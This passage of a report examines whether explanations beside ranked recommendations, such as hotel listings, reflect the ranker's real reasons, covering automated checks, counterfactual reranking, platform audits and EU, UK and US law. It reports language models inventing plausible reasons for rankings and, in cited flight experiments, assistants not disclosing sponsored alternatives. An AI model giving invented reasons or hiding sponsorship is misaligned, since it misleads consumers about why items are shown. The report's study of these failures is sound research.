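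An automatic check can catch many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) used a language model to extract the order, direction and value of each factor from a finished text. Ordinary software then compared these with the attribution table and sent any mismatches to the model that wrote the text, which revised it. In one example, the text had a student going out five times instead of four, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the importance of two factors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models tested, three rounds of rewriting cut the number of unfaithful texts by 90%. A booking site could replace the remaining unfaithful texts with a template.

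### What rewording can add

A sentence can keep every value, direction and rank correct and still contain something new. The site's input for Hotel B is "Hotel B is second because guests rate it 9 out of 10." A language model asked to make this friendlier might write any of the following:

| Addition | Reworded sentence | Why the input doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | "Hotel B is second because its attentive staff earned it 9 out of 10 from guests." | The record doesn't say why guests gave that rating |
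| A comparison | "Hotel B is second because guests rate it 9 out of 10, more than other hotels at this price." | The record doesn't compare hotels by price |
| A degree | "Hotel B is second because nearly every guest loved it, rating it 9 out of 10." | An average doesn't show how many guests loved the hotel |

He and Martens' check covers only order, direction and value, so it would pass all three sentences. Each correctly states that a 9 out of 10 rating put Hotel B in second place. To catch the additions, the site would have to split each sentence into claims and find a record for every one, including those made by words such as "nearly every".

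Prompts sometimes ask for such additions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told their models to suggest why each factor might have had its effect. In their example, the suggested reason is that fouls hurt a team's chance of an award because people dislike aggressive play. That may be true, but the attribution shows only that fouls lowered the prediction. The researchers tried to flag unreasonable additions by measuring how low a probability another language model assigned them. This worked on statements they had altered by hand, but not reliably on text generated from reversed tables, probably because the models had made the false reasons sound sensible.

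### Free writing over retrieved reviews

PRAG receives passages from past reviews instead of the ranker's features, so its text is often more concrete than FIRE's. PRAG's text mentions leaky showers and free WiFi, while FIRE's tends to mention comfort and reliable service. Sani and colleagues call PRAG faithful to the data and FIRE faithful to the model.

An explanation that is faithful to the data relies on other people's experiences, which can differ widely. One guest had stayed at a hotel several times and never been disappointed, but PRAG's explanation for this guest described a flooded bathroom, a blocked toilet and rude staff. Someone may well have had that stay, but the explanation reads as a general description of the hotel.

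Retrieval also doesn't stop the generator from combining its sources badly. If one guest found the rooms quiet and another enjoyed the rooftop bar, the generator could write about a "quiet rooftop bar" that neither guest described. Quoting each review with its date would prevent this and show the reader whose opinion it is. The quotations should still appear under a neutral heading.

### What the prompt can change

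Oshchepkov and Tommasel compared their templates with four prompts for a language model. The minimal prompt contained only the item and a one-sentence description of the ranker. The second added the user's profile and history, the third also had the model reason before explaining, and the fourth had it write as a critic.

The prompts were tested on three rankers. One relied on similar users, another used numbers learned for each user and item, and the third recommended the most popular items. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanations, then rated them from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy. The table gives the average ratings for music.

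| Method | Similar users | Learned numbers | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 3.75 | 3.71 | 1.93 |
| Minimal prompt | 4.17 | 3.62 | 2.53 |
| With user's history | 4.25 | 4.41 | 4.05 |
| With reasoning | 4.36 | 4.42 | 4.16 |
| As a critic | 4.45 | 4.51 | 4.18 |

The popularity ranker does not use the user's tastes, and the prompt stated that the recommendation followed overall trends. Yet when the model also had the user's history, it connected the popular tracks to the user's preferences, and its explanations of these recommendations scored almost as well as those for the personalised rankers. If an explanation gives those preferences as the reason for the recommendation, that reason is invented.

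The template for this ranker cited only the track's broad appeal, which was the real reason for the ranking. It scored 1.01 out of 5 for transparency, the lowest score in the study, compared with 3.71 for the prompt that asked for reasoning. The judge received only the user's profile, the track and the explanation, so its scores could not reflect whether the explanation described the ranker correctly. No human readers took part, and a model may score its own text too high, although explanations by two other models also scored higher than the templates when the prompt included the user's history.

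Oshchepkov and Tommasel suggest that designers could add such explanations to simple or opaque rankers, but they also warn that persuasive text may not reflect the ranker's logic. The warning seems more important, because a company that chose its prompt by these scores would reject the one explanation that gave the popularity ranker's real reason. A well-written template is the safer choice for the line that explains an item's position, and the language model can describe the item elsewhere on the page.

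## Testing explanations against the ranking

A site can test a fixed template once and reuse it, but a language model may introduce a new error each time it writes. The site therefore needs to check the model's text before displaying it, in four steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Match each claim to an approved fact.
3. Check that the fact supports the wording.
4. For each claim about a cause, change the input and rank again.

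The sentence beside Hotel A, "Hotel A is first because of its excellent guest rating and beach location", contains five claims, three about facts and two about causes.

| Claim | Matching record | Does it support the wording? | Result of ranking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A is first | The current order | Yes | Not needed |
| Its guest rating is excellent | Guests rate it 8 out of 10 | **No**, if "excellent" starts at 9 | Not needed |
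| It has a beach location | The hotel stands on a beach | Yes | Not needed |
| The rating put it first | The ranker used the rating | Yes, as a possible cause | **Fails**: A is first without it |
| The beach put it first | **None**: the ranker has no data on beaches | Not reached | Not reached |

Matching catches the claim that Hotel A ranks first because of its beach, the wording check catches the word "excellent", and rerunning the ranking catches the claim that the hotel ranks first because of its rating. The site can still say that Hotel A is first and that it stands on a beach, as long as it doesn't present the beach as the reason for the ranking.

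These checks start from the text, so they can't detect that it leaves out the commission. To catch omissions, the site has to start from the ranking, find the factors that changed the item's position, and check whether the text mentions them.

### Mistakes by the checkers

If the splitting step misses a claim, nothing later will check it. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo split explanations into separate pieces of information and asked people to check the results. The model split explanations of news summaries correctly 96% of the time, but explanations of medical advice only 57%. It missed details, extracted things it should have left out, or confused facts about the patient with suggestions. A one-line hotel explanation is probably closer in difficulty to the news summaries, although a word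 like "because" can add a claim that is easy to miss.

A site can use an entailment model, such as Kabongo and Guigue's sentence-pair judge, for the matching and wording checks. These models decide whether one text supports another. They learn the ordinary meaning of words, so they may accept 8 out of 10 as "excellent" even if the site requires a higher score. Ordinary software can compare the score with the site's threshold more reliably. An entailment model that compares a claim with one record at a time will also struggle with "Hotel C is the cheapest for its type", because that claim depends on several hotels' prices.

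A language model used as a judge can use all the records together and follow written instructions, such as the site's definition of "excellent". But it can fill gaps with general knowledge, and its verdicts depend on which model the site uses and what text it receives. Kabongo and Guigue's two judges ranked different generators first, and one of the judges used by Maier and colleagues counted disclosures that customers never saw.

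Limpijankit and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's judgements with those of three people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On news, the model's kappa with each person ranged from 0.48 to 0.71, while the people's kappa with one another ranged from 0.35 to 0.71. On medical advice, the ranges were 0.54 to 0.74 for the model and 0.73 to 0.76 for the people. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another on news, and somewhat less well on medical advice. Newer models may do better, but a site should still test the model it uses as a judge on explanations with known errors.

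Neither kind of checker can confirm a ranking reason from the text alone, so the fourth step still requires the ranker.

### How small error rates add up

An explanation with several claims is wrong if any one of them is wrong. If a proportion p of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among n claims is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are wrong, an explanation with four claims has an 18.5% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.95⁴). A page with 20 such explanations has a 98% chance of containing at least one error.

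Errors are often correlated, because one bad record can make several claims wrong. The share of four-claim explanations containing an error would be 5% if the errors always occurred together and 20% if they never did.

Suppose 5% of claims are wrong and a judge catches four out of five of them. Then 1% of claims are wrong and undetected, and about 3.9% of four-claim explanations contain an undetected error. If the judge also rejects 5% of correct claims, it will reject 18.5% of fully correct four-claim explanations. Both rates are lower for explanations with fewer claims.

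### Ranking again when there are several stages

When a single formula produces the ranking, it is easy to change an input and rank again. But many recommenders first gather candidates from several programs, called retrieval routes, and merge their lists before scoring. For *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a film recommender with nine routes. Each route returns up to 200 films, a merging rule keeps 200 in total, and a ranker displays the top ten.

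For one user, the ranker put *Mary Poppins* in 15th place, so the film missed the top ten and didn't appear. A route called SimpleX-I2I had never suggested it. Switching off that route alone didn't bring the film into the top ten, and neither did switching off three other routes. But when the researchers switched off all four, *Mary Poppins* rose to sixth. SimpleX-I2I had been supporting other films that competed for the 200 places.

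Li and colleagues call a component responsible for an outcome if changing it would alter the outcome after other changes that had left the outcome the same. They examined 258,809 cases in which a film or product did or did not appear in a user's list. By switching off one component at a time, they found at most 7.45% of the responsible components, and only 0.36% in some set-ups.

Those figures depend on a broad definition of responsibility, which suits an engineer who wants to know how the routes interact. But telling a user "SimpleX-I2I kept this film off your list" would be misleading if the film would have stayed off without that route. For a one-line explanation, it makes more sense to group overlapping factors, then test whether changing the stated factor alone moves the item.

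Li and colleagues' other requirement, which applies to any site, is that the test has to rerun every later stage after changing an input. Switching off a route changes which films compete for the remaining places, so reusing the old merged list would test a ranking that the system would never produce. Likewise, a booking site that removes commission from its scores has to reapply any boost for new hotels before it compares positions.

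### Measures of faithfulness

Researchers also measure how faithful a method's explanations are across many cases. They can count how many of the factors named in the text have high attributions. Compared with the three-hotel average, commission and guest rating both add to Hotel A's lead. The original sentence names the rating and the beach, so one of its two reasons matches. If only the largest attribution counts as high, neither reason matches. The result therefore depends on the researcher's cutoff for a high attribution as well as on the quality of the attributions.

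Other measures remove the stated factors, or keep only those factors, and run the ranker again. Tan and colleagues' necessity and sufficiency record whether the item stays on the list. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, use measures that also show the size of the change. Their explanations name a few items from the user's history, such as films the user has watched. Three of the measures are:

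score left = score without the named items ÷ original score

score recovered = score with only the named items ÷ original score

position measure = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + position without the named items)

A good explanation should have low values for the score left and the position measure, and a high value for the score recovered. The same calculations for Hotel A, with one ranking factor in place of the named items, give conflicting answers:

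| Measure | Commission | Guest rating | Factor it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score left | 0.73 | 0.47 | Guest rating |
| Score recovered | 0.27 | 0.53 | Guest rating |
| Position measure | 0.50 | 1.00 | Commission |

Only the position measure identifies the commission, which put Hotel A first. An explanation of a position should therefore have to pass a test based on positions, because the wrong reason would pass a test based on scores.

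Barkan and colleagues report that their method, SPINRec, outperformed the others they tested on three types of recommender. SPINRec calculates several possible attributions and keeps the one that scores best on a faithfulness measure, so its strong results on such measures are partly due to this selection.

A third approach is to test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the system will do in a new case, as Mayne and colleagues did for self-explanations. Someone told that Hotel A is first because of its guest rating would expect it to stay first if all three hotels paid the same commission, but it would fall to third. The explanation that names the commission leads to the right prediction.

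Limpijankit and colleagues measured this for longer texts by checking whether information described as important in an explanation appeared in the model's output for a new input. With GPT-4 Turbo, 81% to 89% of it appeared in news summaries, but only 51% to 59% in medical advice. They also measured how varied the new cases were, because an explanation can be reliable but apply only to a narrow range of cases. A vague explanation, such as "Hotel A is first because it suits many travellers", can't be tested this way because no result would contradict it.

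### RecPIE's tests against the model and the user

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, tested both whether explanations matched the recommender and whether they matched people's own reasons. In their system, RecPIE, a language model first uses the places someone has visited to write one reason they might like a new place and one reason they might not. A recommender then uses both reasons, along with other data, to predict the person's rating. During training, the language model is rewarded when its explanations make the predictions more accurate.

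To test whether explanations were faithful to the recommender, the researchers took a place mentioned in the explanation out of the person's history and measured how much the predicted rating changed. They did the same with a place the explanation didn't mention. They also replaced one place in the history with one that another person had visited, generated a new explanation, and checked whether larger changes in the prediction went with larger changes in the text.

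| System | Effect of mentioned places ÷ effect of others | Correlation between changes in text and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| RecPIE | 1.71 | 0.798 |
| TallRec | 1.49 | 0.801 |
| ExpCTR | 1.35 | 0.734 |
| LLM2ER-EQR | 1.16 | 0.748 |
| PETER | 1.04 | 0.644 |

In RecPIE, the mentioned places had 71% more effect on average than the others. This is good evidence that the places mentioned in the text tend to matter, but the unmentioned places still had more than half as much effect as the mentioned ones. The test also checks only the places, not the reason drawn from them. According to one explanation, someone would like a coffee shop for its "authentic local character" because they had visited a particular patisserie. Removing the patisserie can't show whether local character affected the prediction.

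The correlation is harder to interpret because RecPIE's recommender uses the explanation as an input, so a change in the text can change the prediction directly. Wang and colleagues describe these tests as necessary conditions for faithfulness and note that RecPIE has no theoretical guarantee that its explanations are faithful.

The test of faithfulness to the user used REASONER, a dataset in which people gave their own reasons for their choices. RecPIE's explanations covered only 29.8% of the aspects that people mentioned, slightly more than the best rival's 28.2%. A match with these reasons, like a match with customers' reviews, wouldn't show why the ranker chose an item.

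Another test used four cases with an obvious reason, such as recommending a Japanese restaurant to someone who had recently visited a sushi bar and a ramen shop. All five systems named the relevant visits every time, so the test didn't show which was better. In a survey of 566 people, participants chose RecPIE's explanation as the most informative 61.5% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the next most popular. The participants couldn't see how the recommender worked, so this is evidence only that RecPIE's explanations were plausible.

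### Tests with unrealistic inputs

A changed input can be unrealistic, such as a luxury hotel with a hostel's price, and therefore unlikely to reveal how the ranker normally behaves. For example, some attribution methods compare a user with an imaginary person with no history. Barkan and colleagues object that such a person is unrealistic, and that recommenders also learn from what people haven't watched. If neither the user nor the imaginary person has watched a film, the method can't attribute any part of the recommendation to that film's absence. SPINRec instead compares the user's history with those of real users.

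An unrealistic input can make a false explanation pass a test. Suppose every hotel on a site pays at least 10% commission, and a test sets one hotel's commission to zero. A learned ranker might push the hotel down because the record looks like an error. The result would then suggest that commission affects the ranking in a way it never does within its normal range.

One remedy is to borrow values from real records. Teofili and colleagues describe a method called CERTA that copies values from one product record into another and counts how often the model's decision changes. For Hotel A, one can copy each input in turn from Hotels B and C:

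| Input copied into Hotel A's record | With B's value | With C's value | Times A loses first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Third | Third | 2 of 2 |
| Guest rating | First | Second | 1 of 2 |
| Price advantage | First | First | 0 of 2 |

The commission makes a difference against either rival, but the rating matters only against a hotel that guests like much less. Borrowed values can still combine in unlikely ways, so a site should discard combinations that don't resemble any real hotel.

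### Audits of Facebook and TikTok

People outside a company can't usually rerun its ranker, but they can control some of its inputs. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues did this in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They bought Facebook advertisements and chose the audience for each one, so they could compare their choices with the text under "Why am I seeing this?".

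A browser extension collected 26,173 advertisements and their explanations from 35 volunteers. The researchers also ran 135 campaigns of their own, of which 96 reached at least one volunteer. In 79 experiments they selected people by two or three attributes, such as interests, but no explanation confirmed more than one of them.

The choice of attribute seemed to follow a rule, since all 52 explanations named the more common attribute when two were of the same type. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding one that nearly everyone meets, such as using Facebook on a mobile device. Quartz reported that Facebook replied that it aims to catch such advertisers by reviewing advertisements before they appear.

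The explanations also suggested reasons that didn't exist. In 65 experiments, the researchers didn't select people by location, yet every explanation said that the advertiser may want to reach people in the volunteer's area. Because of the word "may", the statement wasn't outright false, but Andreou and colleagues reasonably call it misleading.

The audit covered only the advertiser's choice of audience. Facebook then ran an auction to decide which advertisement each person saw, so even a complete list of the advertiser's criteria would not have explained why one advertisement appeared instead of another.

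TikTok later introduced "Why This Video?", a feature that hints at why a video appeared but reveals little about the algorithm, according to Popular Science's *TikTok to tell users the ‘why’ behind ‘For You’*. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested the feature with automated accounts, whose behaviour they knew completely. One account had never commented on anything, but TikTok told it "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos. Some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation.

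These results describe the platforms at the time of the audits and may no longer apply. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier studies of what influences TikTok's recommendations, which took about nine person-months, partly because the site had changed. An earlier study had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but in early 2025 watching a video had the most influence. Choosing a different measure could also reverse a result.

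Mosnar and colleagues obtained the data that TikTok held on their automated accounts. The data suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows, which makes it harder to learn from such accounts how TikTok treats real users. The explanation about comments was still wrong, because the account hadn't made any.

Auditors can make a fairer comparison by copying an account. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, gave several automated TikTok accounts the same starting history and used different controls on each. They found that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to reduce a topic, but that the topic came to dominate many of the feeds again once the negative feedback stopped. Auditors could test an explanation such as "because you filtered for quiet hotels" in the same way, by using the filter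 on only one of two identical accounts.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviewed audit reports produced under the EU's Digital Services Act and criticised them for overlooking how users experience the controls over recommendations.

### What outsiders can establish

An outsider can prove that an explanation is false if it contradicts something the outsider knows or controls, such as an account's own comments. Andreou and colleagues point out that one example is enough to show that explanations don't always meet a standard. Estimating how often they fail takes a larger and more representative sample.

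An outsider can also find contradictions on the page. Hotel B ranks below Hotel A despite having a better guest rating and a better price for its type, so something else must have helped Hotel A. A customer can't tell whether it was commission, past bookings or a boost for new hotels. The owner of Hotel A could learn more by changing the hotel's commission and watching its position, although rivals' prices might change at the same time.

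For shopping assistants, researchers can control much more by building the shop themselves, as Allouah and colleagues did. They can then change a product's position or label and see whether the assistant's choice and its stated reason change together. But this tests the assistant in a mock shop, without the private instructions or payments a real shop might add.

### What the operator has to record

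An insider can settle these questions only if the company has kept enough information to rerun the ranking. Hotel A's score alone isn't enough, because the hotel's position also depended on Hotels B and C.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The search, and the user data the ranker used | An auditor can repeat the same request |
| Every candidate's inputs at the time | Prices and commissions may have changed since |
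| The versions of the ranker and of any later rules | An updated system may produce a different order |
| The candidates and their order after each stage | An auditor can find the stage where a hotel moved or disappeared |
| The generator's version, prompt and approved reasons | An auditor can tell an invented reason from an error in the records |
| The displayed text and the result of each check | The company can measure how often its checks fail |

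Li and colleagues add that an audit should state in advance which result is in dispute, which components it may change and how, and which stages it will rerun. Otherwise two auditors could reach different conclusions from the same records. With all this specified, a separately written version of their system reproduced all 9,121,792 outcomes they checked. Their experiments switched only nine or ten components on or off, giving at most 1,024 combinations. They don't claim that testing every combination would be practical on a large commercial site.

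If a language model does the ranking, the site also needs to record the full prompt and the settings that control randomness. Rerunning the prompt, ideally many times, requires the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time someone complains. The site should therefore test a sample of its explanations while that version is still in use.

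## What the law requires ranking explanations to disclose

A company that keeps the records needed to rerun a ranking could also prove to a court why Hotel A came first, but few laws would require it to. Rules about rankings mostly require a general description of the ranker, which a site can publish once for everybody. Rules that require the reasons for a single outcome apply to decisions that seriously affect a person, such as a refused loan. The explanation beside Hotel A is a specific claim about one hotel that no ranking law required the site to make, but rules against misleading customers may still cover it.

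| Rule | Who is bound | What they must disclose | Would an invented reason breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 (EU) | Online platforms, except small ones | Main ranking parameters and why some count for more | Not by itself |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 (EU) | Platforms that connect businesses with consumers, and search engines | Main parameters, and how payment affects position | Not by itself |
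| Consumer law on search results (EU) | Businesses that let consumers search several sellers' offers | Main parameters, and any paid placement | Only if it hides a payment |
| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | Organisations that make important decisions about people by purely automated means | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to make decisions | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably |
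| Credit rules (US) | Lenders | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | Yes |
| Rules on misleading statements (EU, UK, US) | Businesses that deal with consumers | No set content | Probably, if it could affect a choice |

The GDPR answer is based on a court ruling, and the US credit answer is based on official commentary. The other answers are inferences from the wording of the rules.

### Describing the ranker as a whole

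Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers online platforms that publish material supplied by others, such as marketplaces and social networks. Platforms must set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They don't have to list every parameter, according to *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

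The hotel site could comply by stating that it ranks hotels on guest rating, price and commission, and that it gives most weight to the rating because customers care most about it. This would describe the formula accurately, but a reader who applied it to Hotel A would wrongly conclude that the rating put the hotel first. A longer description wouldn't solve the problem, because the deciding factor can change from one search to the next.

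Article 27 also requires the parameters to "explain why certain information is suggested to the recipient of the service". It is more convincing to read this as requiring a general explanation than an individual reason for each user, because the explanation belongs in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everyone. On this reading, an invented reason shown beside a hotel doesn't breach Article 27.

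The published parameters can still help expose an invented reason. If they don't include beach location, the explanation "first because of its beach location" contradicts them. Checking the parameters wouldn't rule out the claim that the guest rating put Hotel A first, because the rating is a published parameter.

The DSA requires more disclosure for advertisements. Under Article 26, a platform has to identify each advertisement, name who paid for it, and give the main parameters that determined who would see it. This duty applies to each advertisement shown to each reader, so an invented reason in a text like Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" would probably breach it.

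Two EU consumer directives require businesses to disclose general information about how they rank search results. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, covers businesses that let consumers search offers from different sellers. They must give the main ranking parameters and their relative importance in a section that consumers can reach directly from the results. The Consumer Rights Directive imposes a similar duty on online marketplaces.

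The rule on payment is stricter because a regulator doesn't have to show that an omission changed anyone's choice. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive always prohibits showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The 2019 amending directive gives increased commission per transaction as an example of an indirect payment, but excludes ordinary listing fees that aren't intended to buy a better position.

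So it could matter why Hotel A pays more. If the site offered hotels a better position in return for a higher commission, it would have to disclose the payment. If Hotel A merely has an older, more expensive contract, the site could argue that the hotel never paid specifically for its position. Even where the rule applies, the site must disclose only the payment, not its effect on the order. A "Sponsored" label might therefore be enough, although many customers miss such labels or don't connect them with the advice.

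Article 5 of the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation protects the hotels by requiring a platform to tell its business users the main ranking parameters and how they can pay to influence their position. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that these ranking rules are only for business users, whereas Article 27 mainly protects consumers. The owner of Hotel B could learn from these disclosures that commission affects ranking, but not that it kept the hotel from ranking first in a particular search.

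The EU may repeal the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied a proposal to repeal it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The repeal was still a proposal in March 2026, when *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) discussed its effects. A separate law on AI from the same package took effect in July 2026, but it left the P2B Regulation in place.

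Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* notes that the proposal presents the repeals as consolidation rather than a withdrawal of protections. Letslaw's *Digital omnibus regulation* predicts that the repeals will mainly affect sellers, since consumers' rights to information come from other laws. Hotel owners could still use Article 27, but it doesn't expressly require a platform to explain how payment affects ranking.

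### Explaining one decision about one person

An Austrian phone company refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

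CK had therefore received a readable explanation that didn't fit the decision. The Austrian court worried that companies could supply incorrect explanations if people had no way to check them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so an invented reason can't meet the standard. If the assessment used against CK differed from the one she had been sent, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it reached the actual result.

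The Court rejected both a bare formula and a detailed account of every step as explanations, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. But several changes might reverse a decision, as they would for Hotel A's first place, and the Court set no rule for choosing which one to report.

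Checking the explanation may require information the company wants to keep secret. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving CK the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice didn't order that disclosure. It held that a company that objects because of trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

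This right applies only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A ranking of hotels for a weekend away would rarely qualify. The right also concerns how the person's own data is used, so it might not cover the commission a hotel pays.

Rankings of people are more likely to qualify as automated decisions. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if others draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a company that ranks job applicants for employers might owe the applicants an explanation.

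If a person makes the final decision with the help of AI, Article 86 of the AI Act may apply instead. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current text. The article binds the deployer, the organisation using the AI system. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include employment, education and access to essential services but not shopping recommendations. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements.

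An employer might interview only the ten applicants an AI ranks highest and tell the eleventh that she lacked experience, when the AI had marked her down for a gap in her employment. That answer would probably breach Article 86, because experience was not a main element of the decision. According to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, but this applicant could hardly challenge a factor that the employer had concealed.

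The start date of this right is less clear. The Austrian Social Ministry (2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed much of the law on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex. Article 86 isn't in the postponed part, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed part includes the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An employer could argue that until those rules apply, no system legally counts as high-risk and nobody can use the right.

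For high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start, the amended Act applies to operators only if the design later changes significantly. Some applicants may therefore have no right under Article 86 even after December 2027.

US credit law, the source of reason codes, is older and more specific. Official commentary requires a lender's reasons for a refusal to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. A reason that the lender made up, or that a language model added, would breach this rule even if it was true of the applicant. The rule covers lenders' decisions about applicants, so it doesn't apply to a website that only ranks loans.

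### When an invented reason misleads customers

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also prohibits false information, and presentation that deceives the average consumer even if the facts are correct. The deception must concern a listed subject, such as a product's main characteristics or the motives for the commercial practice. "First because of its beach location" is accurate about Hotel A's location but wrong about why the site ranked the hotel first. That seems to fall under "motives", although this interpretation is based on the directive's wording, not on a decided case.

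Regulators don't have to prove that the business intended to mislead or was careless. A site therefore couldn't excuse an invented reason by blaming its language model. Authorities can also require a business to produce evidence for its factual claims. A site that gives a reason for recommending a hotel would then need records of the ranking to support it.

The statement must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The Court of Justice ruled in *Trento Sviluppo* in 2013 that the decision to enter a shop counts, and clicking on a hotel is a plausible online equivalent. The stated reason can matter even if people tend to click on the top hotel anyway, as the site might argue. In the film experiment by Feng and colleagues, the wording of an explanation changed how willing people were to watch the film.

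The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains similar prohibitions. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a business has broken them and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It applied this rule to rankings in its case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU presented its rankings as objective while selling higher positions to companies. LendEDU agreed in 2020 to pay $350,000 to settle the case. Trivago's penalties in Australia were for a similar claim.

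Both cases concerned what a company told customers about its rankings in general. Applying the same rules to the reason shown beside one hotel seems a small legal step, since a specific false claim can mislead as easily as a general one. Such a case would be harder to prove, because evidence that a site sells positions doesn't show why Hotel A came first in a particular search. A regulator would need the inputs for that search to find out.

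A company could also reduce its legal risk by avoiding causal wording. "Guests like the beach" makes no explicit claim about the ranking, so a regulator would have to show that the average consumer reads it as a reason for the ranking. This would be easier to show if the sentence appeared under a heading such as "Why we chose this hotel", because the directive refers to overall presentation.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

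Recent enforcement on ranking transparency has focused on general disclosures. In June 2025, the European Commission made commitments from the marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of its recommender systems. In February 2026, it opened proceedings, which don't in themselves establish a breach, against the online retailer Shein, partly over the transparency of its recommender systems.

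Regulators have also begun to use the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes as dormant for most of its six years. In November 2025, the Italian regulator ordered Refurbed, an Austrian marketplace, to change its general terms and conditions. Booking.com amended its terms in January 2026, at the end of a deadline set by the French regulator. Both cases show that regulators will enforce this law, but changes to standard terms do not settle what a site may write beside a single hotel.

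### Chatbots that recommend products

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the duty applies whatever the system's level of risk. The duty does not require the reasons a shopping assistant gives for its recommendations to be true.

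Whether Article 27 of the DSA applies to a chatbot depends on what kind of service it is. An assistant inside a booking site is part of a platform that the article already covers. A general chatbot that searches the web looks more like a search engine, and Freshfields notes that the duty to describe parameters in terms and conditions doesn't bind search engines.

The EU has allowed for the possibility that a chatbot falls under the DSA's strictest rules, which require services to assess and reduce the risks they create and undergo audits. A recital in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 refers to AI systems that qualify as very large online platforms or search engines, the services those rules cover. The Commission would have to designate any particular chatbot in a separate decision. If it designated a chatbot as a search engine, the chatbot would have to undergo audits but wouldn't have to give users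 the description that Article 27 requires.

The proposed repeal of the Platform-to-Business Regulation would matter more for chatbots classed as search engines than for booking sites. The regulation requires search engines to publish their main ranking parameters, but the similar duty in consumer law doesn't cover search engines. Unless lawmakers move the duty elsewhere, the repeal could mean that these chatbots might not have to publish a general description of how they rank products. Göhsl points out that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest technology companies, also relies on the regulation's definition of a search engine, and argues that lawmakers need to adapt that act to AI in any case.

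The ban on hidden paid placement has no exception for search engines. In the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, most replies that mentioned a sponsored alternative didn't disclose the sponsorship. A real booking site whose assistant did this could be breaking the ban, if a conversational reply counts as search results. The rules on misleading statements apply either way, because they cover what a business tells consumers in any format.
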